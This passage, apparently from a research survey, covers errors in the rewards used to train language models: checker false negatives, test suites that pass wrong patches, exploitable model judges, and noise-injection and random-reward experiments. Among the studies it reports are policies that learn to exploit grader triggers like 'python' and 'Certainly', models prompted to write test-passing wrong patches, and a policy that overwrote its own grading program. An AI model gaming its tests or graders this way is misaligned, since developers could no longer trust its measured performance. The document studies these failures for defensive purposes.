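Rule-based checkers for mathematics rarely accept a wrong answer but often reject a correct one. Gupta and Joshi report that Huang and colleagues found that at least 99% of the answers these checkers accepted were correct. But on average, the checkers rejected 7% to 14% of correct answers in mathematics and 42% to 65% on general science questions. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Cai and colleagues found that a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones.

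The paper on TinyV, a small model that rechecks rejected answers, reports an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, of which 38.5% were correct. This share of rejections can be much higher than the share of correct answers that a checker rejects, and it rises as the policy improves. For example, suppose a policy answers 857 of 1,000 questions correctly and the checker rejects 10.4% of the correct answers. It then rejects 89 correct answers and all 143 wrong ones, so 38% of its rejections are errors.

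In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) measured false negatives without anyone having to judge the answers. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their mathematical meaning, so any rejection by a checker was an error. Xin ran the rewrites through four checker configurations, scoring each only on the kinds of rewrite it is meant to handle. A text normaliser from the DeepSeekMath line of work accepted 95.2%, and a cascade that tries textual, numerical and symbolic comparison in turn accepted 87.3%. Two configurations of Hugging Face's Math-Verify library accepted 79.9% and 53.8%.

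The two Math-Verify configurations disagreed on half of the rewrites, so changing one setting can change a large share of the rewards. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures in the default configuration, whereas earlier accounts blamed the difficulty of parsing LaTeX, the notation in which models write formulas. For example, the default configuration accepted one half written as a LaTeX fraction but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop.

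The cascade never rejected a correct answer, but it returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites. Because it tolerates a relative error of 0.01%, it also accepted every off-by-one answer when the reference was 10,000 or more, and none when the reference was smaller. Its false-positive rate on off-by-one answers averaged 16% across all references.

Xin did not train any models, and real policies do not produce these rewrites in equal proportions. The full-stop fault could remove reward on every prompt or on none, depending on whether the policy ends its answers with a full stop. Such habits also make errors cluster within a GRPO group. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures on eight responses to the same prompt, although the prompt's difficulty may explain part of it.

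Answer keys also introduce errors. When Zhu and Kang collected a model's wrong answers to use as false labels, 16.4% were actually correct and had been marked wrong because the key was incomplete or the checker missed an equivalence. They also found annotation errors in 62% of a sample of Text2SQL tasks, which ask a model to turn a question into a database query. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a widely used set of human labels on the individual steps of solutions.

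### Test suites that accept wrong programs

Small test suites accept wrong programs. In 2023 the EvalPlus project made the test suite for HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, 80 times larger. Gupta and Joshi report that the largest drop in models' measured success rates was 19% to 29%, depending on how many attempts counted, and that 11% of HumanEval's own reference solutions were faulty. Stricter suites can also reject correct programs. For MBPP, another set of short Python problems, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that an extended suite rejected, but on inspection only about half of these programs were wrong.

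Larger tasks are harder to test. Each of the 500 tasks in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark gives a model a real bug report and the code it refers to. Hidden tests then check whether the model's change to the code, called a patch, fixes the bug. For 49 of these tasks, Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked a language model to write wrong patches that would pass the tests. Rajan ran the patches that passed on the same inputs as the developers' own fix, called the gold patch, and counted a task as hackable if a passing patch behaved differently from the gold patch.

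With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 22.4% of the tasks were hackable. An earlier version of the study reported 28.6%, but on three tasks the supposed exploit was the gold patch or equivalent to it. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the rate was 57.8% on the same tests. The attacker could see the tests and part of the gold patch, which a policy in training normally can't. When Rajan withheld the gold patch, Sonnet 5.5's rate fell to 32.0%. A different result isn't always wrong, since a bug can have several valid fixes. If we count only differences on inputs described in the bug report, the rates are 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5.

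Rajan also attacked R2E-Gym, a collection of training tasks, and found 2 to 4 hackable tasks out of 16. All these figures measure how many tasks have a loophole that a determined attacker can find. They are not estimates of ρ+, because most wrong patches do not use the loophole.

Rajan's audit of existing training data is closer to the rewards a policy receives in training. SWE-smith, a project that plants bugs in real code, released the coding sessions used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, each kept because its final patch passed the tests. Rajan compared 873 of these patches with the reference fixes, and 19.4% gave a different result on inputs described in the bug report. A model reviewer judged 6.9% of the patches to be wrong fixes and most of the other differences harmless. The share judged wrong was 5.4% for R2E-Gym's data and 2.3% for a newer set from Nvidia. Rajan had excluded patches identical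 to the reference from the SWE-smith and R2E-Gym data, so the share of all rewarded patches that were wrong is slightly lower for those two.

The measured rate of wrong patches that pass tests depends heavily on how strictly an auditor defines "wrong". *TestJack* (2026) describes a system that writes new tests for each passing patch, based on requirements the patch may have violated. By Rajan's account, the system refuted 34.4% of 4,487 passing attempts on five benchmarks, and 43.5% on one of them, DeepSWE. Rajan examined 1,344 other passing patches for DeepSWE and confirmed 12 (0.9%) as wrong, but 542 of the 1,344 (40%) differed from the reference on a requirement stated in the task. The two audits may therefore have found differences at similar rates but used different standards for which differences made a patch wrong.

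### Test suites that reject correct programs

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the opposite fault, in which tests reject correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation that the description did not specify, and in 18.8% they checked for features that it did not mention. For example, one test suite imports a function named `get_annotation`, which appears nowhere in the task, so a correct fix that uses another name fails before its behaviour is tested.

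The 59.4% figure is probably too high for the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model kept failing. The faulty tasks it found make up about 16% of all 500, which is a minimum because the audit did not cover the rest. Even 16% is high, given that OpenAI had three experts check each of 1,699 candidate tasks before keeping these 500.

OpenAI then recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). The two reviews differed most over tests that let incomplete fixes pass, which the engineers named as the main fault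 in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%.

Repairing such tests takes a lot of work. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking faults that AI agents had flagged. The project repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, together two-thirds of the original set. Rajan then looked for wrong patches that would pass the tests on 100 of the repaired benchmark's tasks, and found them for 23.

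Automatic repair can introduce new faulty tests. When Rajan asked a language model to write tests that would block known wrong patches, 61.9% of the 105 tests with a clear result rejected the gold patch. A developer can filter out such tests by first running every new test on the gold patch. In *CodeMidas*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) used such checks along with other filters, and trained a better policy on 5,545 filtered tasks than on about 8,000 unfiltered ones.

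Some automatic graders did much better. Terminal-Bench-Science grades scientific outputs such as fitted parameters and reconstructed maps. Rajan instructed an AI agent to cheat on it, and the agent failed on all 61 tasks it attempted. When Rajan corrupted the reference outputs, for example by scaling them or adding noise, 5 of 40 graders accepted some of the corrupted versions. In formal mathematics, the proof assistant Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings, including trivially true statements and unprovable ones.

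### Model judges

Language models that judge answers usually accept wrong answers more often than they reject correct ones. On MATH-500, Cai and colleagues found that a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers. J (1 minus the two error rates) was therefore about 0.50 for the language model and 0.90 for the rules. Few studies compare the two methods on the same problems, and this one tested only one language model as a judge. El Mansouri and colleagues found that the reward model AceMath-7B-RM, in contrast, erred mostly by rejecting correct answers.

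Outside mathematics, judges often score a response against a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. Gupta and Joshi report that one weak judge had a false-positive rate of 10.3% and a false-negative rate of 6.8% on medical rubrics, and 19.8% and 4.4% on science rubrics. They compared the judge with a panel of stronger models, so these rates exclude any mistakes that the panel shared with the judge. Even a judge that applies a rubric correctly can reward a bad answer if the rubric omits something important.

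Average error rates also understate the risk in training because some errors are easy to trigger. Several judges approve text that contains no answer. In tests that Gupta and Joshi summarise, Llama-3-70B approved short inputs without content about 81% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B about 67%, GPT-4o about 15% and o1 about 6%. These are older models, and the ranking does not simply follow size. In another study, verifiers that write out a judgement were fooled by simple patterns in up to 77.9% of cases, while verifiers that only output a score were much more resistant.

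A panel of judges helps less than one might expect. If nine judges are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right 98% of the time. But Gupta and Joshi report a study by Kohli in which nine leading models carried only about as much information as two independent ones. The usual formula for the effective number of votes is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. For nine judges to count as two, r must be about 0.44. Kohli also tried other ways of combining the votes, but these closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting.

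This matters for Rajan's figures too, because only models judged which rewarded patches were wrong. A second reviewer agreed with the first on 79% of cases, and counting a patch as wrong if either reviewer rejected it raises the rate for SWE-smith from 6.9% to 10.5%. Both reviewers were Claude models, so they may make the same mistakes, which their agreement would not reveal. Another judging task was to say whether a new test would block a particular wrong patch. Of the judge's positive verdicts, Rajan could check 61 by running code, and 30 of those were false.

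The table gathers the main figures.

| Reward source | Measured error | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences, InstructGPT | 27% disagreement | Labelers compared with one another |
| Human preferences, HH-RLHF and SHP | 39% and 48% of examples flagged | Cleanlab flags, Pan and colleagues |
| Ratings, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback | 3.6% and 6.1% of examples flagged | Cleanlab flags, Pan and colleagues |
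| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | ρ+ = 0%, ρ− = 10.4% | Model answers, Cai and colleagues |
| Rule-based checkers, science | ρ− = 42% to 65% | Huang and colleagues, as Gupta and Joshi report |
| Four answer-checker configurations | 4.8% to 46.2% of equivalent answers not accepted | Constructed rewrites, Xin |
| Tests, SWE-bench Verified | 22.4% or 57.8% of 49 tasks accept a patch that differs from the reference | Two attackers of different strength, Rajan |
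| Tests, R2E-Gym | 2 to 4 of 16 tasks accept a wrong patch | One attacker, Rajan |
| Tests, three sets of training data | 2.3% to 6.9% of rewarded patches wrong | Execution, then model review, Rajan |
| Tests, SWE-bench Verified | 59.4% of 138 hard tasks faulty | Engineers' review, OpenAI |
| Tests, SWE-Bench Pro | 27.4% or 34.1% of 731 tasks broken | Agents' or engineers' review, OpenAI |
| Tests written by a language model | 61.9% of 105 reject the reference | Execution, Rajan |
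| Language-model judge, MATH-500 | ρ+ = 33.6%, ρ− = 16.2% | Model answers, Cai and colleagues |
| Reward model AceMath-7B-RM | ρ+ = 2%, ρ− = 39% | Planted mistakes, El Mansouri and colleagues |
| Weak rubric judge, medicine | ρ+ = 10.3%, ρ− = 6.8% | Panel of stronger models, as Gupta and Joshi report |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because they measure different things. A task with a loophole may still grade almost every ordinary attempt correctly, and two labelers may disagree without either being wrong. None of these audits compares human preferences with test results on the same programs.

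### Why error rates change during training

Nearly all these audits used a fixed set of responses, but a policy's responses change as it learns. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that worked without a reference answer and accepted 32% of wrong answers from weak models and 83% from strong ones. It also rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. These figures come from comparing different models, and Gupta and Joshi note that researchers have not directly measured whether audits on fixed responses understate exploitable errors during reinforcement learning.

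A small audit can also miss a rare fault that training later makes common. If an auditor checks 300 wrong responses and finds no false positives, the true rate could still be as high as 1% at the 95% confidence level. A training run might sample 80,000 responses, eight for each of 10,000 prompts. A type of wrong response that appears once in 1,000 responses and always passes would earn the reward about 80 times, and each reward would make it more likely to appear again.

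Developers can't detect verifier errors from the training reward alone, because it rises both when the policy improves and when it learns to exploit a false positive. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the information available during training is generally not enough to detect wrong responses that a verifier accepts, so developers need separate evidence about which responses are correct. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring false positive and false negative rates on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training, and testing model judges with inputs designed to fool them.

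## Experiments that add errors to a correct reward

Audits count a reward's errors but don't measure how much they harm training. To measure that, researchers start with a reward they trust, such as an exact check of a sum, and corrupt it in a known way. They train one policy on the corrupted reward and another on the original, then score both with the original. Rad and colleagues used this design when they flipped unit-test results. Its weakness is that the researchers choose the errors, and the easiest errors to program may not resemble a real checker's mistakes.

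### Flipped verdicts on mathematics answers

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems, using PPO without a KL penalty. A response earned 1 if its final answer matched the key and 0 otherwise. For a random share of the questions, the researchers reversed the reward on every response, so that wrong answers earned 1 and correct ones earned 0. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 5% to a peak of 75.85% with correct rewards, and to 72.02% with rewards reversed on 40% of questions. Training failed with rewards reversed on 50% of questions, where J is 0.

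Reversing 40% of the verdicts leaves J at 0.2, a loss of four-fifths of the signal, yet the model's accuracy fell by less than four points. A second experiment helps explain why the drop was so small. Lv and colleagues stopped checking answers and instead gave the model a reward of 0.025 each time it used one of 40 phrases, such as "First I need to". They capped the total at 1 and penalized repetition. Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then fell because the model kept going back over its reasoning until it ran out of space. In one example, it did this after it had already found the right answer.

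Lv and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to reason before this training began, and that reinforcement learning mainly brought out the habit, which can appear even in responses with wrong answers. Their second experiment also makes the first less reassuring about noise, because most of the climb from 5% to 76% did not require any knowledge of the correct answers. Checking answers added 5.6 points to the peak achieved by rewarding the phrases alone. Reversing 40% of the verdicts removed 3.8 points, a loss about two-thirds the size of that gain.

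The reversed verdicts probably also harmed training less than a faulty answer key would have. A wrong key rewards one particular wrong answer, whereas a reversed verdict rewards every wrong answer to the question, and those answers may have little in common. The published curves cover 150 steps at a batch size of 128, or at most 19,200 questions, so training hardly ever repeated a question with the same false verdict.

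Other models tolerated fewer errors than Qwen. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B did worse than Qwen even with correct rewards, and Gupta and Joshi report that its training collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of the verdicts. J is still 0.4 at that rate, so the theory predicts only slower learning.

Lv and colleagues ran a similar test with preference-based rewards. They saved a reward model at three stages of its training, when it picked the more helpful of two responses 65%, 75% and 85% of the time, and trained a policy on each version. GPT-4o compared the policies' answers to 200 open-ended questions. The policy trained with the 85% version beat the one trained with the 75% version by a net 4%, or about eight questions, while the policy trained with the 65% version was clearly worse. If its errors were random flips, the 65% version would have a J of 0.3, higher than in the mathematics run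 that lost only four points. A half-trained reward model probably makes systematic errors, which may explain the greater harm, but the two tasks differ in too many ways to be sure.

### Flipped unit tests

Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for all responses to a question because they expected flips of single responses to do little except slow training. Experiments on code suggest otherwise. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained two models with GRPO on 374 MBPP problems, sampling 16 programs per problem. Each problem has three unit tests, and a program's reward is the share it passes. With a probability of 10%, the researchers flipped each test result separately, all three results for one program, one test's results for all 16 programs, or every result in the group at once.

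The table gives the average reward on 90 held-out problems at the end of training, scored with the real test results. Before training, Qwen3 8B scored 0.487 and GLM4 9B scored 0.609.

| Results flipped together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None (correct rewards) | 0.884 (4 runs) | 0.884 (3 runs) |
| Every result in the group | 0.883 (6 runs) | 0.895 (3 runs) |
| One test, all programs | 0.881 (2 runs) | 0.869 (1 run) |
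| All tests, one program | 0.863 (2 runs) | 0.835 (1 run) |
| One test, one program | 0.852 (2 runs) | 0.864 (1 run) |

Each test result was wrong 10% of the time in all four noisy conditions, yet errors shared by the whole group did less harm. GRPO's comparison within the group explains why. In the earlier group of eight programs, the two correct ones had advantages of +1.73 and the six wrong ones −0.58. Flipping every verdict reverses the signs and changes nothing else. If p is the probability of a flip and A the correct advantage, the average advantage is

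(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

At p = 0.1 the policy therefore keeps 80% of the signal, however many of the programs are correct.

Flipping each program's reward separately does more damage once the policy is good. If all 16 programs in a group are correct and their rewards all flip together, every program gets zero. The rewards are still equal, so the policy learns nothing from the error. If each reward flips separately with a probability of 10%, at least one of the 16 correct programs is marked as failing in 81% of such groups. When exactly one is marked as failing, GRPO gives that correct program an advantage of nearly −4. For pass-or-fail rewards, El Mansouri and colleagues' formula implies that separate flips at this rate leave 76% of the average signal on a problem the policy solves 25% of the time, but only 50% on one it solves 95% of the time.

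Plesner and colleagues tested a range of flip rates only for whole-group flips, the mildest kind. With correct rewards, Qwen3 8B scored 89.0%, averaged over two late evaluations. The score fell by less than one point at flip rates up to 20%, by 2.0 points at 30% and by 8.4 points at 40%. These estimates are imprecise because each rate had only three to six runs. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The interval covers only the variation between training runs on the same 90 problems, so the uncertainty for new problems is larger.

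The measured effect of the errors also depends on the metric. At a flip rate of 40%, the policy solved problems less reliably, with the share of programs that passed all three tests falling from 81.4% to 75.6%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts stayed at 89.4%.

Part of the reward also remained correct. A response without a code block always received −0.25, and early responses often reached the length limit before producing one. Even at a flip rate of 50%, the policies peaked at 0.599 on average, above their starting score, before falling to 0.355 late in training. Some of the gain in every run may therefore come from learning to finish an answer, which the flips did not affect. The researchers also redrew the flips each time a problem came up again, whereas a real test suite with a missing case produces the same error every time.

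Plesner and colleagues also tried unequal rates of false positives and false negatives, but their design could not show which did more harm. For each group, one random draw determined whether every failure became a pass, and a separate draw determined whether every pass became a failure. If only one of these changes happened, all the test results in the group became equal and gave the policy no information about correctness. Swapping the two rates therefore produces practically the same distribution of advantages.

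In a preliminary test on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, flipping the rewards of whole groups at a 30% rate did not lower the score. But training with correct rewards raised the score only from 54.0% to 60.0%, so any harm from noise would be hard to detect, and each setting was run only once.

In a more realistic test, Plesner and colleagues replaced the test runner with a language model that read the program and predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 as the judge, the policy's true score peaked at 0.871, compared with 0.900 when real test results were used. With a 4-billion-parameter version, it peaked at 0.704 early in training and fell to 0.652 by the end, while the judge's scores kept rising. Gao and colleagues saw the same pattern in over-optimization.

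Both judges accepted more than 90% of the programs that really passed, but a larger share of the small judge's acceptances were wrong. This suggests that false positives caused the damage but doesn't establish it, because the researchers measured each judge on the outputs of the policy it had trained, and a worse policy gives any judge more wrong programs to accept. They also did only one run per judge.

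### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues compared random flips with systematic errors. They used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because a program can check every answer exactly. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each training step used new sums, so the models could not memorise answers.

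The systematic false negatives depended on format. For example, one corrupted checker rejected correct answers if the response contained the LaTeX marker that opens a displayed formula. For systematic false positives, the checker accepted either any answer within 10% of the true one or any response that contained a particular word. The table shows the share of new sums that each trained model solved on its first attempt.

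| Error in the reward | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random, ρ+ = 0.5 | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Random, ρ− = 0.5 | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Correct answers with the formula marker rejected | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Answers within 10% accepted | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Responses with "Certainly" accepted | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Responses with "python" accepted | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues say that with random errors or systematic false negatives, training reaches a similar result later. That fits most of the runs, but OLMo was still 13.5 points short after 500 steps when half of its correct answers were rejected. Rad and colleagues' late-training formulas predict such a slowdown, though Qwen lost slightly more from false positives.

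The policy can avoid a systematic false negative by changing how it writes. In the most extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English, which at first meant almost all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that caused the language detector to make mistakes. Both models then learned to do the sums. If the checker rejects all answers on one subject, changing how it writes doesn't help the policy, and it learns nothing about that subject.

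False positives had the opposite effect because the policy learned to produce them. When the checker accepted answers within 10% of the correct value, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every response then earned the reward, so the advantages fell to zero and accuracy stopped improving, which Egashira and colleagues call a plateau. The policy rewarded for "Certainly" also reached a plateau. It opened its responses with the word and still worked through the sum, but getting better at the sum would have earned it little extra reward.

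The word "python" caused a collapse, and the policy lost the ability it had started with. It began to write Python-like code instead of just adding the word to its usual working. It followed the code with a block containing a made-up output, and gave the number in that block as its answer.

To explain why one word was so much worse than the other, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

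C(t) = average of A* over the responses that contain t

A* is the advantage a response would have with correct rewards. In the group of eight programs, if a phrase appears in both correct programs and one wrong one, C is (1.73 + 1.73 − 0.58) / 3 = +0.96. If it appears only in wrong programs, C is −0.58. A positive C means the policy's responses with the phrase are already better than average, so rewarding the phrase partly rewards good responses.

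The researchers then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time rewarding a different three-word phrase that appeared in 5% to 15% of its initial responses.

| Phrase always rewarded | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

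Phrases that went with correct answers led to a plateau whether they were common or rare at the start. Phrases that went with wrong answers did great harm if they started out common and almost none if they started out rare. With the common phrase "reason step by", the policy ended up repeating the prompt's instructions instead of answering, while with the rare phrase "let me verify", it dropped the phrase and learned the sums normally. Rad and colleagues' model may explain the difference, since correct answers also earn the reward and can displace a phrase that starts out rare.

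Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted answers by allowing errors only above the true value, or only below it. This one-sided checker made fewer false positives at the start of training than the two-sided one, but it trained a worse policy, especially with OLMo. They suggest that one-sided errors steadily push the policy to overestimate or underestimate.

The trigger also has to earn the reward reliably to make training collapse completely. When the checker accepted "python" only 80% of the time, training was long delayed but did not collapse completely, and at 50% the policy did not learn to exploit it. Correct answers always earned the reward, so they were the better choice once the policy could find them. The same false positive did not harm Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which never wrote "python" during training.

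When a correct checker was used on one training step in ten, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing the collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases, the policy kept producing the trigger but also learned to give correct answers, which satisfied both checkers.

The outcomes were the same across three repeated runs and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, but the errors were artificial and the tasks were all arithmetic. Gupta and Joshi collect cases with less artificial verifiers. In one, 94% of the outputs from a policy trained against a language-model judge were just the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted. Against another judge, five of ten runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers. In an experiment with rubrics, researchers deliberately gave a judge eight biases. Policies learned to exploit six of them after 68 to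 478 steps, and took longer to find the ones less related to the task.

### Rewards that ignore the answer

The largest error an experiment can add is to assign rewards by coin toss, regardless of the response. J is then 0, and the theory predicts that the policy will drift without improving on average. However, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

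Random and other uninformative rewards often failed to improve Llama 3 and OLMo 2, and Gupta and Joshi report that some of these models got worse. Qwen's gains from such rewards mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics competition. Researchers disagree about what effect random rewards had on Qwen on the older test.

#### Clipping

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to GRPO's limit on how far it can change each token's probability. The algorithm usually makes several updates from one batch of responses, and the limit across those updates is often about 20% up or down. Once a probability passes the upper limit, a positive advantage has no effect, but a negative one still lowers it. Past the lower limit, only a positive advantage has an effect. If the advantages are random, updates outside the permitted range therefore move the probability back towards it on average.

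For a common token, that push can only be upward. A token with a probability of 90% never reaches the upper limit, because a 20% increase would take it above 100%. It can fall below the lower limit of 72%, where the average push is upward. Random updates therefore tend to make common tokens more common, which reinforces whatever the policy already does most often.

Qwen2.5-Math often reasoned by writing Python code without running it. Shao and colleagues found this habit in 65% of responses before training and in more than 90% after training on uninformative rewards. Lambert, a co-author of the paper, notes in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that accuracy rose along with the habit. Clipping can amplify bad habits as well as good ones. Writing code without running it also ruined Egashira and colleagues' models on sums, where the habit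 went with wrong answers. Amplifying common habits that don't help would not improve a model, which fits the failures with Llama and OLMo.

#### Contaminated benchmarks

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers a different explanation, that Qwen had already seen the test. According to Gupta and Joshi, when the researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed 54.6% correctly, whereas Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. If so, random rewards might help the model recall answers instead of working them out. The researchers also trained on a new benchmark with correct, random, and inverted rewards, and with rewards for matching a wrong answer that the model often gave. Only correct rewards produced stable gains.

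*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers that appear to switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. But its tests count a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A model could also start getting a question right because it writes more code or makes fewer slips, so choosing questions this way partly assumes the conclusion.

#### Model strength

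*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both accounts. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the clipping bias is too small to act as a learning signal, and random rewards also improve some models outside the Qwen family. The paper argues that clipped random updates mainly change the policy's entropy (how widely it spreads its choices), and that strong models benefit from these updates.

Concentrating a model's attempts on its most frequent answer raises accuracy when that answer is usually right. For example, accuracy rises if the model answers correctly in 40% of attempts and spreads the other 60% over many wrong answers, but falls if a single wrong answer takes up 50% of attempts. The effect can be large even without training. In tests by Egashira and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B solved 20.6% of sums at the usual sampling temperature of 1 and 53.3% at 0.6, which favours the model's most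 likely tokens.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* responds to the charge of contamination by noting that its training problems do not appear in the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. This makes it less likely that the training problems leaked, but the test problems, which the charge also concerns, could still have leaked.

#### A low starting score

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu question the size of the gain, arguing that several reinforcement learning papers, including Shao and colleagues', use baseline scores lower than the models can achieve without training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post to the original work, supports their argument. It reports that a meaningless prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt. If that figure is in percentage points, changing the prompt raised the score nearly as much as training on coin tosses did.

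These explanations are compatible. Clipping could reinforce a model's common habits, which in Qwen might include writing useful code and recalling memorized answers. A better prompt could also bring out these habits. If any of these explanations is right, a gain on MATH-500 is weak evidence that a reward was accurate. Correct rewards raised the score only 7.7 points more than random rewards did, so researchers using this model and test could easily conclude that noise hardly matters. Whether models learn well from wrong labels is a separate question, and Zhu and Kang have challenged the claim that they do.

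### How far the results agree

Gupta and Joshi argue in their survey that most of the conflicting results concern different kinds of error. Lv and colleagues and Plesner and colleagues found that training tolerates many randomly flipped verdicts, while Zhu and Kang found that answer keys containing the model's own typical mistakes harm training. Training reinforces these mistakes because they recur across prompts, whereas random flips follow no consistent pattern. According to the survey, random errors mostly slow learning, errors the policy cannot trigger lower accuracy gradually or do limited harm, and false positives it can trigger lead to a plateau or a collapse.

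Differences in training set-up explain some of the remaining conflict. El Mansouri and colleagues reported that random errors lowered scores by up to 30.7 points, far more than Lv and colleagues found. But El Mansouri's group trained for a fixed time with a KL penalty and without clipping. When they restored clipping in a short test, the score with noisy rewards rose by about 6 points.

A policy's behavior before reinforcement learning also affects whether it learns to exploit the reward. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the policy could overwrite the program that graded it. Only two of eight models learned to do this through reinforcement learning alone. When researchers first trained six models on examples of which 1.2% contained the trick, two of them, both Qwen models, began using it within 100 steps and their true scores collapsed. Llama-3.1-8B hardly used it even after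 this training.

Gupta and Joshi's survey leaves the dispute over random rewards open because the competing studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. The distinction between kinds of error also does not explain why Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of the verdicts, since those errors were random and J was positive. Gupta and Joshi also list conflicting advice on whether developers should mainly avoid false positives or maximise J. They attribute the advice to avoid false positives to Plesner and colleagues, but the latest version of the Plesner paper states that its experiments do not establish this preference.

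Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a model from the Qwen family. Most of the tasks were mathematical, and several central results are based on a single run. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of verifier errors in long tasks where a model acts as an agent, such as repairing a large code base.

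## Experiments that clean preference labels and reward models

A developer usually starts with a flawed reward and wants to know how much fixing it would help. In RLHF, cleaner labels help only if they produce a better reward model and that reward model then produces a better policy. Many studies test only the first step, reporting how accurately the reward model ranks held-out responses. The experiments below also trained policies, although most of them created the errors by flipping labels in an existing dataset.

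### What flipped labels cost the policy

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, trained one reward model on clean labels and another after flipping 30% of the labels at random. They then used PPO to train a policy against each. On helpfulness prompts, the clean-label policy won 74.3% of its comparisons and the noisy-label policy won 48.7%. These figures add up to more than 100%, so the policies were not competing with each other. In the paper's usual procedure, GPT-4 compares a policy's response with a reference answer from supervised fine-tuning, but the paper does not name the judge or the opponent for this test.

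The researchers also used a larger reward model from the OpenAssistant project in place of human judges. It scored the second policy lower late in training, and that policy had moved further from its starting point than the first had. The theory of random flips predicts neither result, because smaller differences between scores should keep the policy closer to its starting point.

But the theory assumes enough data for the flips to average out. A real reward model trains on a limited number of pairs and can memorise false labels. It may then misjudge other responses that resemble the mislabelled ones, turning random label errors into systematic reward errors. This would explain the late decline, though the experiment did not test it.

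Flipped labels did less damage under direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Flipping 20% of the labels lowered the policy's win rate from 86.0% to 83.5% on helpfulness and from 71.0% to 69.5% on harmlessness, counting ties as half a win. The lower flip rate accounts for some of the difference. DPO also has no separate reward model whose mistakes the policy could learn to exploit.

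Zhang and colleagues ran another test without adding errors. They trained a reward model on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons and recorded its loss on each pair. The loss is high when the model's scores contradict the label. They then trained new reward models on different halves of the data and used each one to train a policy. The table gives the share of comparisons that each policy won and lost.

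| Labels used to train the reward model | Helpfulness: won, lost | Harmlessness: won, lost |
|---|---|---|
| Half with the lowest loss | 40.7%, 21.6% | 64.3%, 17.7% |
| All labels | 32.0%, 25.0% | 40.3%, 20.7% |
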